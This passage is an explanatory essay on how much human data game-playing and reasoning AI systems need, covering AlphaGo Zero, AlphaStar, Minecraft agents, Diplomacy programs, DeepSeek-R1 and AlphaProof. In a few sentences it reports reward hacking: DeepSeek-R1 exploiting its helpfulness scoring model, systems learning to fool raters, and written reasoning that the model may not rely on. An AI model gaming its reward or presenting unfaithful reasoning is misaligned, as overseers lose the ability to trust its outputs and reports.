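Go might have been a special case, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and don't change if the board is rotated, which suits the type of network that DeepMind used. In chess, pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board at once. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same loop to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, training a separate network for each game from random play. Their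 program, AlphaZero, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours.

Silver and colleagues report that in the 2018 evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. During training, it discovered and regularly played each of the 12 chess openings that people play most often.

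### Why the human games could go

Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had learned by self-play but reached only a weak amateur level, so the properties of Go can't be sufficient for success. DeepMind also needed deep networks, a search inside the training loop and a great deal of computation. But several properties of Go and chess were probably necessary, as one can see by taking them away.

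Exact rules let the program work out what follows any move at almost no cost. The three-day run needed about

4.9 million games × 150 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 1.2 × 10^12 simulations

If each had been a one-second trial in the physical world, they would have taken about 37,000 years. A program can instead learn to predict the consequences of its moves, as DeepMind's MuZero later did for the same three games, but MuZero still needed millions of quick games to learn from. When every attempt requires a laboratory or a customer, starting with random moves is impractical, so demonstrations remain useful.

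Training corrects the network's estimates using z, the game's result, so each game needs a clear winner. Human Go players stop when they agree on who holds which territory, and the usual scoring isn't well defined if a game ends before that. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a slightly modified version of the rules that a program can apply to any final position. Essays have no comparable scoring rule. A developer could use people's ratings, or a model trained to predict them, but training would then depend on human data again. The system would also learn to write whatever earned high ratings, including anything that fooled the raters.

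Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can't tell from the results which moves were better. A game between equals yields one bit of information, while a game that one side has a 1% chance of winning yields about 0.08. KnightCap, an earlier chess program, did learn from a strong computer opponent, but it started with piece values that people had set by hand. In tasks with no opponent, such as proving theorems, someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. A program that plays only against itself also risks learning to exploit its own current weaknesses. The first AlphaGo reduced this risk by choosing opponents at random from its earlier versions.

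Finally, a Go program doesn't have to cooperate with anyone. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that holds up against perfect play also holds up against people, however strange they find it. Drivers do have to cooperate. Cars that learned only among copies of themselves could settle on either side of the road, since both work equally well, and some would end up on the wrong side for the country they drive in. More self-play wouldn't help, because which side is right depends on a convention that can only be learned from people's behaviour.

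Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which the players' interests are opposed and neither can hide anything from the other. StarCraft, Minecraft and Diplomacy each lack at least one of the properties that made Go and chess suitable.

### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games but still relied on some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list what they gave it: the rules, the scoring method, the board's 19 × 19 grid layout, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change it. AlphaZero did not use the last of these. Both programs also received the position as exact data, so they never had to recognise a stone or pick one up.

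People also supplied the method. Monte Carlo tree search came from Go programs written about a decade earlier, and the network design came from image recognition. On the same self-play data, switching from the older type of network to the newer one added more than 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. The researchers also tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run.

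This inheritance is small compared with 160,000 games, and most of it isn't specific to Go. It resembles what Zador thinks a genome provides, a structure and a way of learning that leave the content to be learned from experience. The rules of Go also came from a long human search. People kept playing Go for thousands of years because a few simple rules produced a deep game, and DeepMind didn't have to find such a game before training a program to play it.

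### Whether dropping the games saved computation

Silver and colleagues write that learning without human games takes "just a few more hours" than learning from them, which is true of elapsed time but leaves out the machines that played the games. At 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games take about 3,400 days of machine time, so more than 1,100 machines must have been playing at once for three days. AlphaZero also used far more chips to generate games than to train the network, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for the games and 64 newer ones for training.

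The network's design implies that it took about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP to evaluate one position, from which one can estimate the computation for the three-day run:

- playing the games: 1.2 × 10^12 simulations × 1.6 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP
- adjusting the network: 700,000 updates × 2,048 positions × 3 × 1.6 × 10^10 ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP

The factor of 3 allows for the extra work of calculating how to change the weights. Learning from human games needs only this training computation, assuming the training is about as long. AlphaGo Zero passed the human-trained player within a day, or about a third of the run, using roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching that level without human games therefore took roughly 90 times as much computation. This ratio is rough because the human-trained network may have been nearly as strong well before its three days of training ended, and AlphaGo Zero may have passed it well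 before the end of the first day.

This is close to the fair test of imitation's value described earlier. The saving was about two orders of magnitude, far fewer than the 14 that separate Grok 4 from the evolution anchor. A small saving is to be expected here, because even a beginner gets useful feedback from playing an equal opponent. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where random attempts almost never earn a reward.

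Human games also save a smaller share of the search as the target level of play rises, because they can replace only the part that people have already done. The 40-day run spent most of its time beyond that point, so a head start worth a day or less would have saved little of its compute. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". Advocates of learning from scratch still cite it this way. But by the same method of estimation, the 40-day run took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of Llama 3's pretraining compute, to master a single board game.

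## StarCraft, Minecraft and Diplomacy: what human data still supplies

AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games because even a beginner learns something useful from playing an equal opponent, and because a Go program never has to cooperate with anyone. In StarCraft II and Minecraft, by contrast, an agent that starts with random actions almost never stumbles on the skills it needs. Diplomacy, a seven-player game, requires cooperation. A program can learn a great deal from its own games of Diplomacy, but it ends up with habits that other players don't share.

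### AlphaStar and the human replays

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. An agent chooses among about 10^26 possible actions at each of thousands of steps in a ten-minute game. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research problem, reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

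Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar was playing better than 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three parts to its training:

1. A network learned to predict every action in 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. It also learned to follow a summary of a player's strategy, such as the first 20 buildings and units they made. This imitator alone played better than 84% of ranked players.
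2. Reinforcement learning rewarded copies of the network for winning. The agents also paid a penalty whenever their action probabilities moved away from the imitator's, and in some games they earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human replay.
3. The agents played in a league, against current and past versions of one another. Playing past versions kept the main agents from forgetting how to beat old strategies. Some agents had the sole purpose of finding weaknesses in the others, which pushed the main agents to fix them.

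The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The researchers measured what the human games contributed by removing them step by step in a simplified version of the experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races. In the ratings below, a bot that never acts scores 0.

| How the agent used human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
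| Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent without human data scored far below the game's weakest built-in bot, Very Easy, which scored 418. These runs were much shorter than the full league, and a longer run might have done better.

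Reinforcement learning improved the imitator by 604 points when the penalty and the strategy rewards kept the agent near human play, but by only 84 points without them. So the replays were useful throughout training, whereas AlphaGo used its human games mainly at the beginning.

### Why exploration fails in StarCraft

Vinyals and colleagues consider an agent that has learned to fight with ground units and wins half its games against copies of itself. If it occasionally builds aircraft, it will use them badly and win perhaps 30% of those games, so reinforcement learning will make aircraft rarer. Skilled use of aircraft might win 60%, but the agent would have to carry out thousands of steps well before seeing any of that benefit.

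The replays avoid this problem because they show players who already use aircraft well. An agent that starts by imitating those players can compare competent air play with competent ground play, and the penalty stops it from abandoning either one too soon.

StarCraft strategies can also beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Among the agents playing Protoss, one of the game's three races, the researchers counted about 3 million such cycles that included at least one of the weakness-finding agents. An agent that trains only against its latest self can go round a cycle without improving. It needs a wide range of opponents, and human strategies were a ready source of variety.

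No agent trained from random play seems to have reached AlphaStar's level in StarCraft II since. The nearest comparison is OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a team game with similar difficulties. It beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players without learning from human games. But its developers designed detailed rewards by hand, simplified some rules, and scripted parts of the play.

### Learning Minecraft from video

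Minecraft has no opponent and no set goal. Players wander through a randomly generated world, collect materials and make tools. Researchers often use getting a diamond as a test because it takes a long chain of steps. A player has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron in a furnace, and make an iron pickaxe to mine diamond.

People have posted a great deal of Minecraft video online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a cheap way to recover the missing actions. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They then used it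 to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second model on that video to predict each action from the earlier frames alone.

Labelling takes much less data than imitation because the labelling model is given the frames that follow each action. If a block disappears in the next frame, the player was probably pressing the attack key. A model that has to act doesn't have those later frames, so it must predict what a person would want to do. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of recordings, costing around $2,000, would have been enough to train the labelling model.

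The imitator was a weak player, making a crafting table, an early step towards better tools, 0.19 times per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. But it made a large difference as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The researchers gave agents ten minutes in a new world and rewarded them for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a step beyond finding a diamond.

| Starting point | What the agent learned |
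|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost nothing; it never reliably collected wood |
| Imitator | Everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces |
| Imitator with extra training on videos of the early game | The whole chain, including a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of attempts and found diamonds in almost 20%. Skilled human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of attempts, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12%.

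The agent with random weights failed at the first step even though it would have earned a reward for a single log. Breaking a log with the normal controls takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks half the time at random would do this with a probability of

(1/2)^60 ≈ 10^−18

on any given try, and the whole training run contained only about 1.4 × 10^10 frames. Rewards for intermediate steps don't help an agent that can't reach any of them.

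As in StarCraft, the agents did much worse without a penalty for departing from the imitator's behaviour. They learned to collect wood and make crafting tables, then stopped improving after 100,000 attempts. Baker and colleagues think these agents forgot later skills while practising earlier ones. For example, the imitator's training data showed people smelting iron, but an agent gets no reward for smelting until it can mine iron ore, and by then reinforcement learning may have overwritten what it learned from the imitator.

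### Diamonds without human recordings

DreamerV3 later collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025). It learns a world model that also predicts rewards, and practises mostly on 15-step sequences predicted by that model. Another network estimates the rewards beyond those 15 steps. Practising this way lets DreamerV3 learn far more from each step in the real game.

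All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. By the end of training, though, the agents still found diamonds in only 0.4% of attempts.

DreamerV3 also played an easier version of the game than VPT did:

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | About 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | A short list of actions, with ready-made ones for crafting |
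| Breaking blocks | Normal | Made easier, with no need to hold a key for long |
| Information | The screen | A small image, plus lists of items held and health |
| Rewards | For each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe | For each of 12 items on the way to a diamond |
| Time per attempt | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Practice in the game | 1.4 × 10^10 frames | 10^8 frames |
| Attempts that found a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

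Several other standard algorithms in DreamerV3's experiment, also trained without human data, got as far as an iron pickaxe under the same conditions. VPT's agent that started from random weights and used mouse and keyboard controls couldn't reliably collect wood. The simpler controls therefore probably account for much of the progress up to the iron pickaxe, while the world model accounts for the last step to diamonds, which none of the other methods reached.

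DreamerV3 needed much less compute, training for about nine days on one graphics chip, while VPT's largest imitator took about as long on 720 older chips. But VPT's agents found diamonds about 50 times as often, in a third of the time per attempt and with harder controls. Nobody has shown that an agent can do this from random weights with a mouse and keyboard. Dreamer 4, a later version described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), took the same line of research back to recordings by learning its model of Minecraft from recorded play.

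### Diplomacy with two players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight a war in Europe for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time, and a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders for their armies and fleets. People normally negotiate between turns, but researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

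Most strong programs started from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained theirs, DipNet, on more than 150,000 of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, wanted to know whether better exploration could replace them. Their program, DORA, chooses its orders in four steps:

1. A network suggests 50 likely sets of orders for each player.
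2. A search looks for an equilibrium among the suggestions, meaning a choice for each player that they couldn't improve by changing it alone.
3. The program takes good suggestions and randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. If a change would do better against the equilibrium, the program adds it to the list and searches again.
4. During training, the networks learn to suggest the orders that the search preferred and to predict its estimate of who is winning.

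The third step is the new form of exploration, which changes a few orders in a set that is already good. In one position from a real game, Austria had millions of possible sets of orders, and only two could force a French army out of a key region. A random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries, and local changes find such moves much more often. An agent trained with local changes reached a rating of 1,023, compared with 927 for one trained without the third step and 956 for one that considered random orders from the whole range.

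Bakhtin and colleagues first trained DORA on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five strong human players, including the top-ranked player on the website where they competed, played 26 games against it. DORA scored 87% on average, or 78% after a correction for luck. It had seen no human games and received no rewards for intermediate steps, so an enormous number of possible moves doesn't by itself make human data necessary. However, an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games.

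### Why good play among copies can fail

In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one agent at a time against six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would average 14.3%. No people took part. The main opponent was SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, so the results show how DORA does against humanlike players but not directly how it does against people.

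| One agent | Against six copies of | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | The first DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was slightly below average among SearchBots, but a SearchBot among DORAs had almost no chance, so DORA was not simply weaker. The two DORAs in the last two rows differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

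The explanation lies in how Diplomacy players cooperate. An attack usually needs support from another unit, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. Suppose two players would both benefit from attacking a third, either in the north or in the south, and the attack works only if they choose the same place. If a fraction *q* of the other players choose the north, then

chance that north works = *q*

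chance that south works = 1 − *q*

Each player does better by choosing whichever direction, north or south, the others choose more than half the time. A population that always chooses the same direction is therefore stable, because nobody gains by changing alone. Self-play that starts near an even split will settle on north or south by chance. If an agent from an all-south population joins players who choose north 90% of the time, it will match them only 10% of the time, even though its strategy was optimal among its own copies. If a game has five unrelated choices of this kind, two separate training runs have a (1/2)^5, or about 3%, chance of settling all of them the same way.

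Go avoids this because its two players have nothing to coordinate. Games with more than two players can avoid it too. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play reached superhuman strength in six-player poker, probably because poker players don't have to coordinate with each other to do well.

Paquette and colleagues had already seen a milder form of the problem. Self-play made DipNet stronger against other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people, even though it had first been trained on human games.

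### Keeping the agent near human play

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of their agent that started from human games. In one variant, the network that suggested orders during self-play stayed as it was after training on human games, while the rest of the agent kept learning. In the other, self-play updated that network too. The table shows how one copy of each variant performed against six SearchBots.

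| Training updates | Human suggestions kept fixed | Suggestions changed by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.3% | not reported |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

The fixed version scored more than twice the 14.3% average and over three times DORA's score. But both versions got worse among humanlike players as training went on, presumably because the agents were adapting to each other. The best result came from stopping training early.

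Stopping early is a crude solution, since it also stops the agent from improving. A method described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds the limit into the search instead. The agent chooses its probabilities π to make the following as large as possible:

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / h(a))

Q(a) is the expected result of action *a*, and h(a) is the probability that an imitator of human players would choose it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human play, and λ sets how much it costs. For a single decision, the best probabilities are proportional to

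h(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose 60% of people would support an ally's attack in the north, 10% would support one in the south, and 30% would leave the army idle. Each attack has an expected result of 0.5, and staying idle has 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the agent chooses north 84% of the time, south 14%, and idle 2%. It rarely makes the common human mistake of staying idle, but it still chooses north six times as often as south, because the two attacks have the same expected result and only the human data distinguishes them.

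The size of λ matters once the agent trains against copies of itself. If the copies begin to favour the south, the expected result of choosing south might rise to 0.55. The agent would still choose north 77% of the time with λ at 0.1, but with λ at 0.01 it would choose south 96% of the time and lose the human convention.

According to the 2022 paper, earlier researchers found that adding such a penalty to a Diplomacy search let it predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation while playing much more strongly. This is useful because the agent needs to know both what people will do and what would be best.

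### Which uses of human data exploration could replace

In StarCraft and Minecraft, human data mainly led agents to skills and rewards that random play would almost never reach. In seven-player Diplomacy, the agent also learned from it how other players were likely to behave.

Better exploration can, in principle, replace human data as a way to find good strategies. DORA did this completely in two-player Diplomacy, and DreamerV3 did it partly in Minecraft. Learning StarCraft from scratch remains unsolved, but the rules don't make it impossible, so the obstacle is the number of attempts it would take. Training language models meets the same obstacle when the reward comes only at the end of a long task.

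Some of what replaces human recordings is still human knowledge, in a much smaller form. DreamerV3's list of 12 rewarded items came from people who knew how to get a diamond. Choosing 12 items in order from the game's 400 or so takes about

12 × log₂ 400 ≈ 104 bits

which is tiny compared with 70,000 hours of video. VPT's agents had a similar list, however, and it was no use to the one that started from random weights. A short list works only if the agent can already get from each item to the next by its own exploration.

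Exploration can't teach an agent which of two equally good conventions people use, because the rules don't settle it. The agent has to learn this from people, though not necessarily from a large archive. It could learn a convention by playing with them, and a choice between two equally good options takes only one bit of information. But a game like Diplomacy has many such conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can lose them if it goes on to train against itself.

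StarCraft depends less on conventions because its two players never have to cooperate. Vinyals and colleagues still used human strategies partly to prepare AlphaStar for how people were likely to play, because an imperfect agent can lose to a strategy it has never encountered. Language depends on convention far more than any of these games. Nothing about a stove makes "hob" the right word for it, so a system that talks to people has to learn the word from them.

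## Reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained language model

A language model has to learn its words from people, but software can check whether it solved an equation correctly. Since 2024, developers have used such checks to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The developers start with a pretrained model, give it questions with checkable answers, and use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely.

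### Training on checked answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses. For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning. It samples at a temperature of 1, so the answers differ.
2. Software checks the final answers. For maths it compares the result with a stored answer, and for programming it runs the code on test cases. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and there is a separate reward for keeping the reasoning apart from the answer.
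3. The software compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

4. Gradient descent makes every token of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

If one answer in 16 is right and all 16 get the same format reward, the advantage A is 3.87 for the right answer and −0.26 for each wrong one. If eight are right, A is 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the question.

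A small penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model. AlphaStar's penalty kept its agents near human play throughout training, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepSeek's penalty therefore slows the change without keeping the model close to human text.

### Why pretraining comes first

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 tries. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

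1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%

so about one group in seven gives the model something to learn from. Once the success rate reaches 10%, the chance is 81%, and learning speeds up.

A model with random weights is in a very different position. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it writes one particular 50-token answer with a probability of about

(1/100,000)^50 = 10^−250

Even if a billion different wordings counted as right, the chance would be only 10^−241. At one FLOP per attempt, all the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor would allow only 10^41 attempts.

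Shorter answers don't solve the problem. Every answer on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, is a whole number below 1,000, so a program that guesses at random is right about once in 1,000 tries. But rewarding these lucky guesses would teach the program no mathematics.

Pretraining lets a language model succeed often enough to learn from rewards, as imitation did for the Minecraft agents that otherwise couldn't collect a log. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning.

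*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of Guo and colleagues' paper, reports that in DeepSeek's early experiments, reward training brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reward training worked on models with 32 billion weights or more. Size isn't the only factor, though, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, later reached 22.3% on AIME through reward training, compared with 7.9% for the chat version of the same model.

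### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's main experiment started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers had usually trained a base model to imitate good answers before using any reward. DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. They also point out that such solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering, an omission Medawar complained about in scientific papers.

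The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, far above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

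Guo and colleagues present a sudden rise in the model's use of "wait" as an "aha moment" in which it learned to rethink. The word became much more common after about step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, which they say caused a jump in attempt length and performance. Some of the apparent change in reasoning may therefore come from the longer limit.

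The scores could also reflect memorised answers, since the 2024 AIME took place before the July 2024 cut-off for the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-token sequences with test questions, but this can't catch paraphrases. The model also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cut-off, so memorisation is unlikely to account for most of its success.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward didn't depend on which one the reasoning used. The Diplomacy agents drifted in a similar way, because a reward for winning doesn't determine which convention to follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports more broadly that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning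 would lead a reader to that answer, or that the model relied on the reasoning.

### What "zero" leaves out

The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but DeepSeek discarded much less human data.

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Human examples of the task | None | Many in the pretraining text, none added afterwards |
| Source of problems | Its own games | Mostly questions that people wrote |
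| Test of success | The rules of Go | Stored answers and software tests |
| Search during training | 1,600 simulations per move | None |

R1-Zero's training used no human demonstrations of reasoning written for that purpose. But it started from a model pretrained on human text, so it is closer to the first AlphaGo, which also started from human examples, than to AlphaGo Zero.

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code. This gave the model many examples of reasoning, so it could produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could select from. Some web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from another AI system. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B improved,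 which suggests that a model doesn't need to copy machine reasoning, though it may need to learn from human reasoning.

### What R1 added back

R1-Zero was hard to read and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built its successor, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. The researchers collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, people checked the results, and the base model learned to imitate them.
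2. Reward training resumed, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.
3. The model learned to imitate about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 contained reasoning, mostly the model's own successful attempts, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. In a last round of reward training, other models also scored answers for helpfulness and safety.

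The table shows how the scores changed. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard compares the model's replies with those of a version of GPT-4.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| GPQA | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
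| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6% | 77.0% | 92.3% |

The human contribution made R1 much more useful to people, but R1-Zero remained better on the science questions and the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek limited training on the helpfulness scores to the last 400 steps because the model learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring model.

### Whether reward training adds ability

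The jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model acquired new skills, or that it began to use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving each model many attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success is

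1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem. Reward training raises this to 90% on 70% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one try per problem, the base model solves 10% of them and the trained model solves 63%. With 128 tries, the base model solves nearly all of them and the trained model solves only 70%.

Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few tries, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one try, but lowered the share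 solved within 256 tries.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. Unlike the model trained with reward, a version that imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed ahead of its base model however many tries the researchers allowed.

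They also found that the base model rated the trained model's solutions as about as likely as its own most typical ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from two problems, and the measure averages over all the tokens in a solution. Suppose a 5,000-token solution contains ten decisive tokens that the base model is 100 times less likely to write. The average would hardly change, because

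10 × ln 100 / 5,000 ≈ 0.009 nats per token

but the base model would be 10^20 times less likely to make all ten choices. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the gain in similar terms, as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reward training would eventually beat the base model. One of the programming models they tested was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. In 2025, Nvidia researchers tried longer training in a project called ProRL. Their small model beat the one it started from across a wide range of *k*, including on some tasks that the original never solved in any number of tries. The largest gains came where the original was weak. However, the original had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

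Lifan Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could learn to combine skills through reward. They taught it simple text operations, then rewarded it for applying them in succession, and it learned to handle combinations it had not practised. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion, claiming that reward training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model when the training follows a planned curriculum.

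Other evidence suggests that reward training mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites findings that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. In one experiment it cites, starting an answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the benefit of reward training. The paper still described the question as unsettled in October 2026.

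The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so a base model's "potential" depends on how many tries it gets. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a base model that gets each step right half the time would succeed about once in a million tries, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed 36% of the time. The base model can do every step but can't do the task in practice. Reward training clearly produces this kind of improvement, but there is much less evidence that it can teach steps that nothing in pretraining prepared the model for.

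### One result for a long attempt

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy criticized reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may write for a minute and receive a single reward, which training then applies to every step. If the model wasted half the attempt on a mistake before recovering, a high reward makes the mistake more likely too. People, by contrast, review what they did and decide which parts were useful. Karpathy still thinks earlier methods were much worse.

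The mistakes partly average out, because dead ends should be more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, but this takes many attempts. R1-Zero's training included

10,400 steps × 512 attempts ≈ 5.3 million attempts

Each right-or-wrong result in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit, so all the results together carry less than a megabyte. At the Chinchilla figure of 2.4 bits per token, the pretraining text contained about 7 million times as much information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws the same contrast.

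This seems to support the view that R1-Zero's ability was already in the base model. But AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random weights with the results of only 4.9 million games in its first run, so a small number of results doesn't by itself limit what a system can learn. AlphaGo Zero learned much more from each game because its search gave the network a target for every move.

DeepSeek tried to give its model similar guidance and failed. The researchers first considered rewarding each reasoning step, but it is hard to say where one step ends or whether it is right, and a model that scores steps can be exploited. They then tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text allows far more continuations than a board game, and they couldn't train a network to evaluate unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

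### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics removes some of these difficulties. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a writer applies small commands called tactics, and the software checks each one. A program can therefore explore possible proofs without a person to judge them, just as it can explore possible games of Go using the rules.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines Lean with an AlphaZero-style search. Its network has 3 billion weights and went through three stages of training:

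1. It learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It tried to prove or disprove millions of statements and learned from the results. Each tactic cost one point, which encouraged short proofs.

AlphaProof had no opponent to practise against, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million natural-language maths problems into Lean, with many versions of each, for a total of around 80 million. AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

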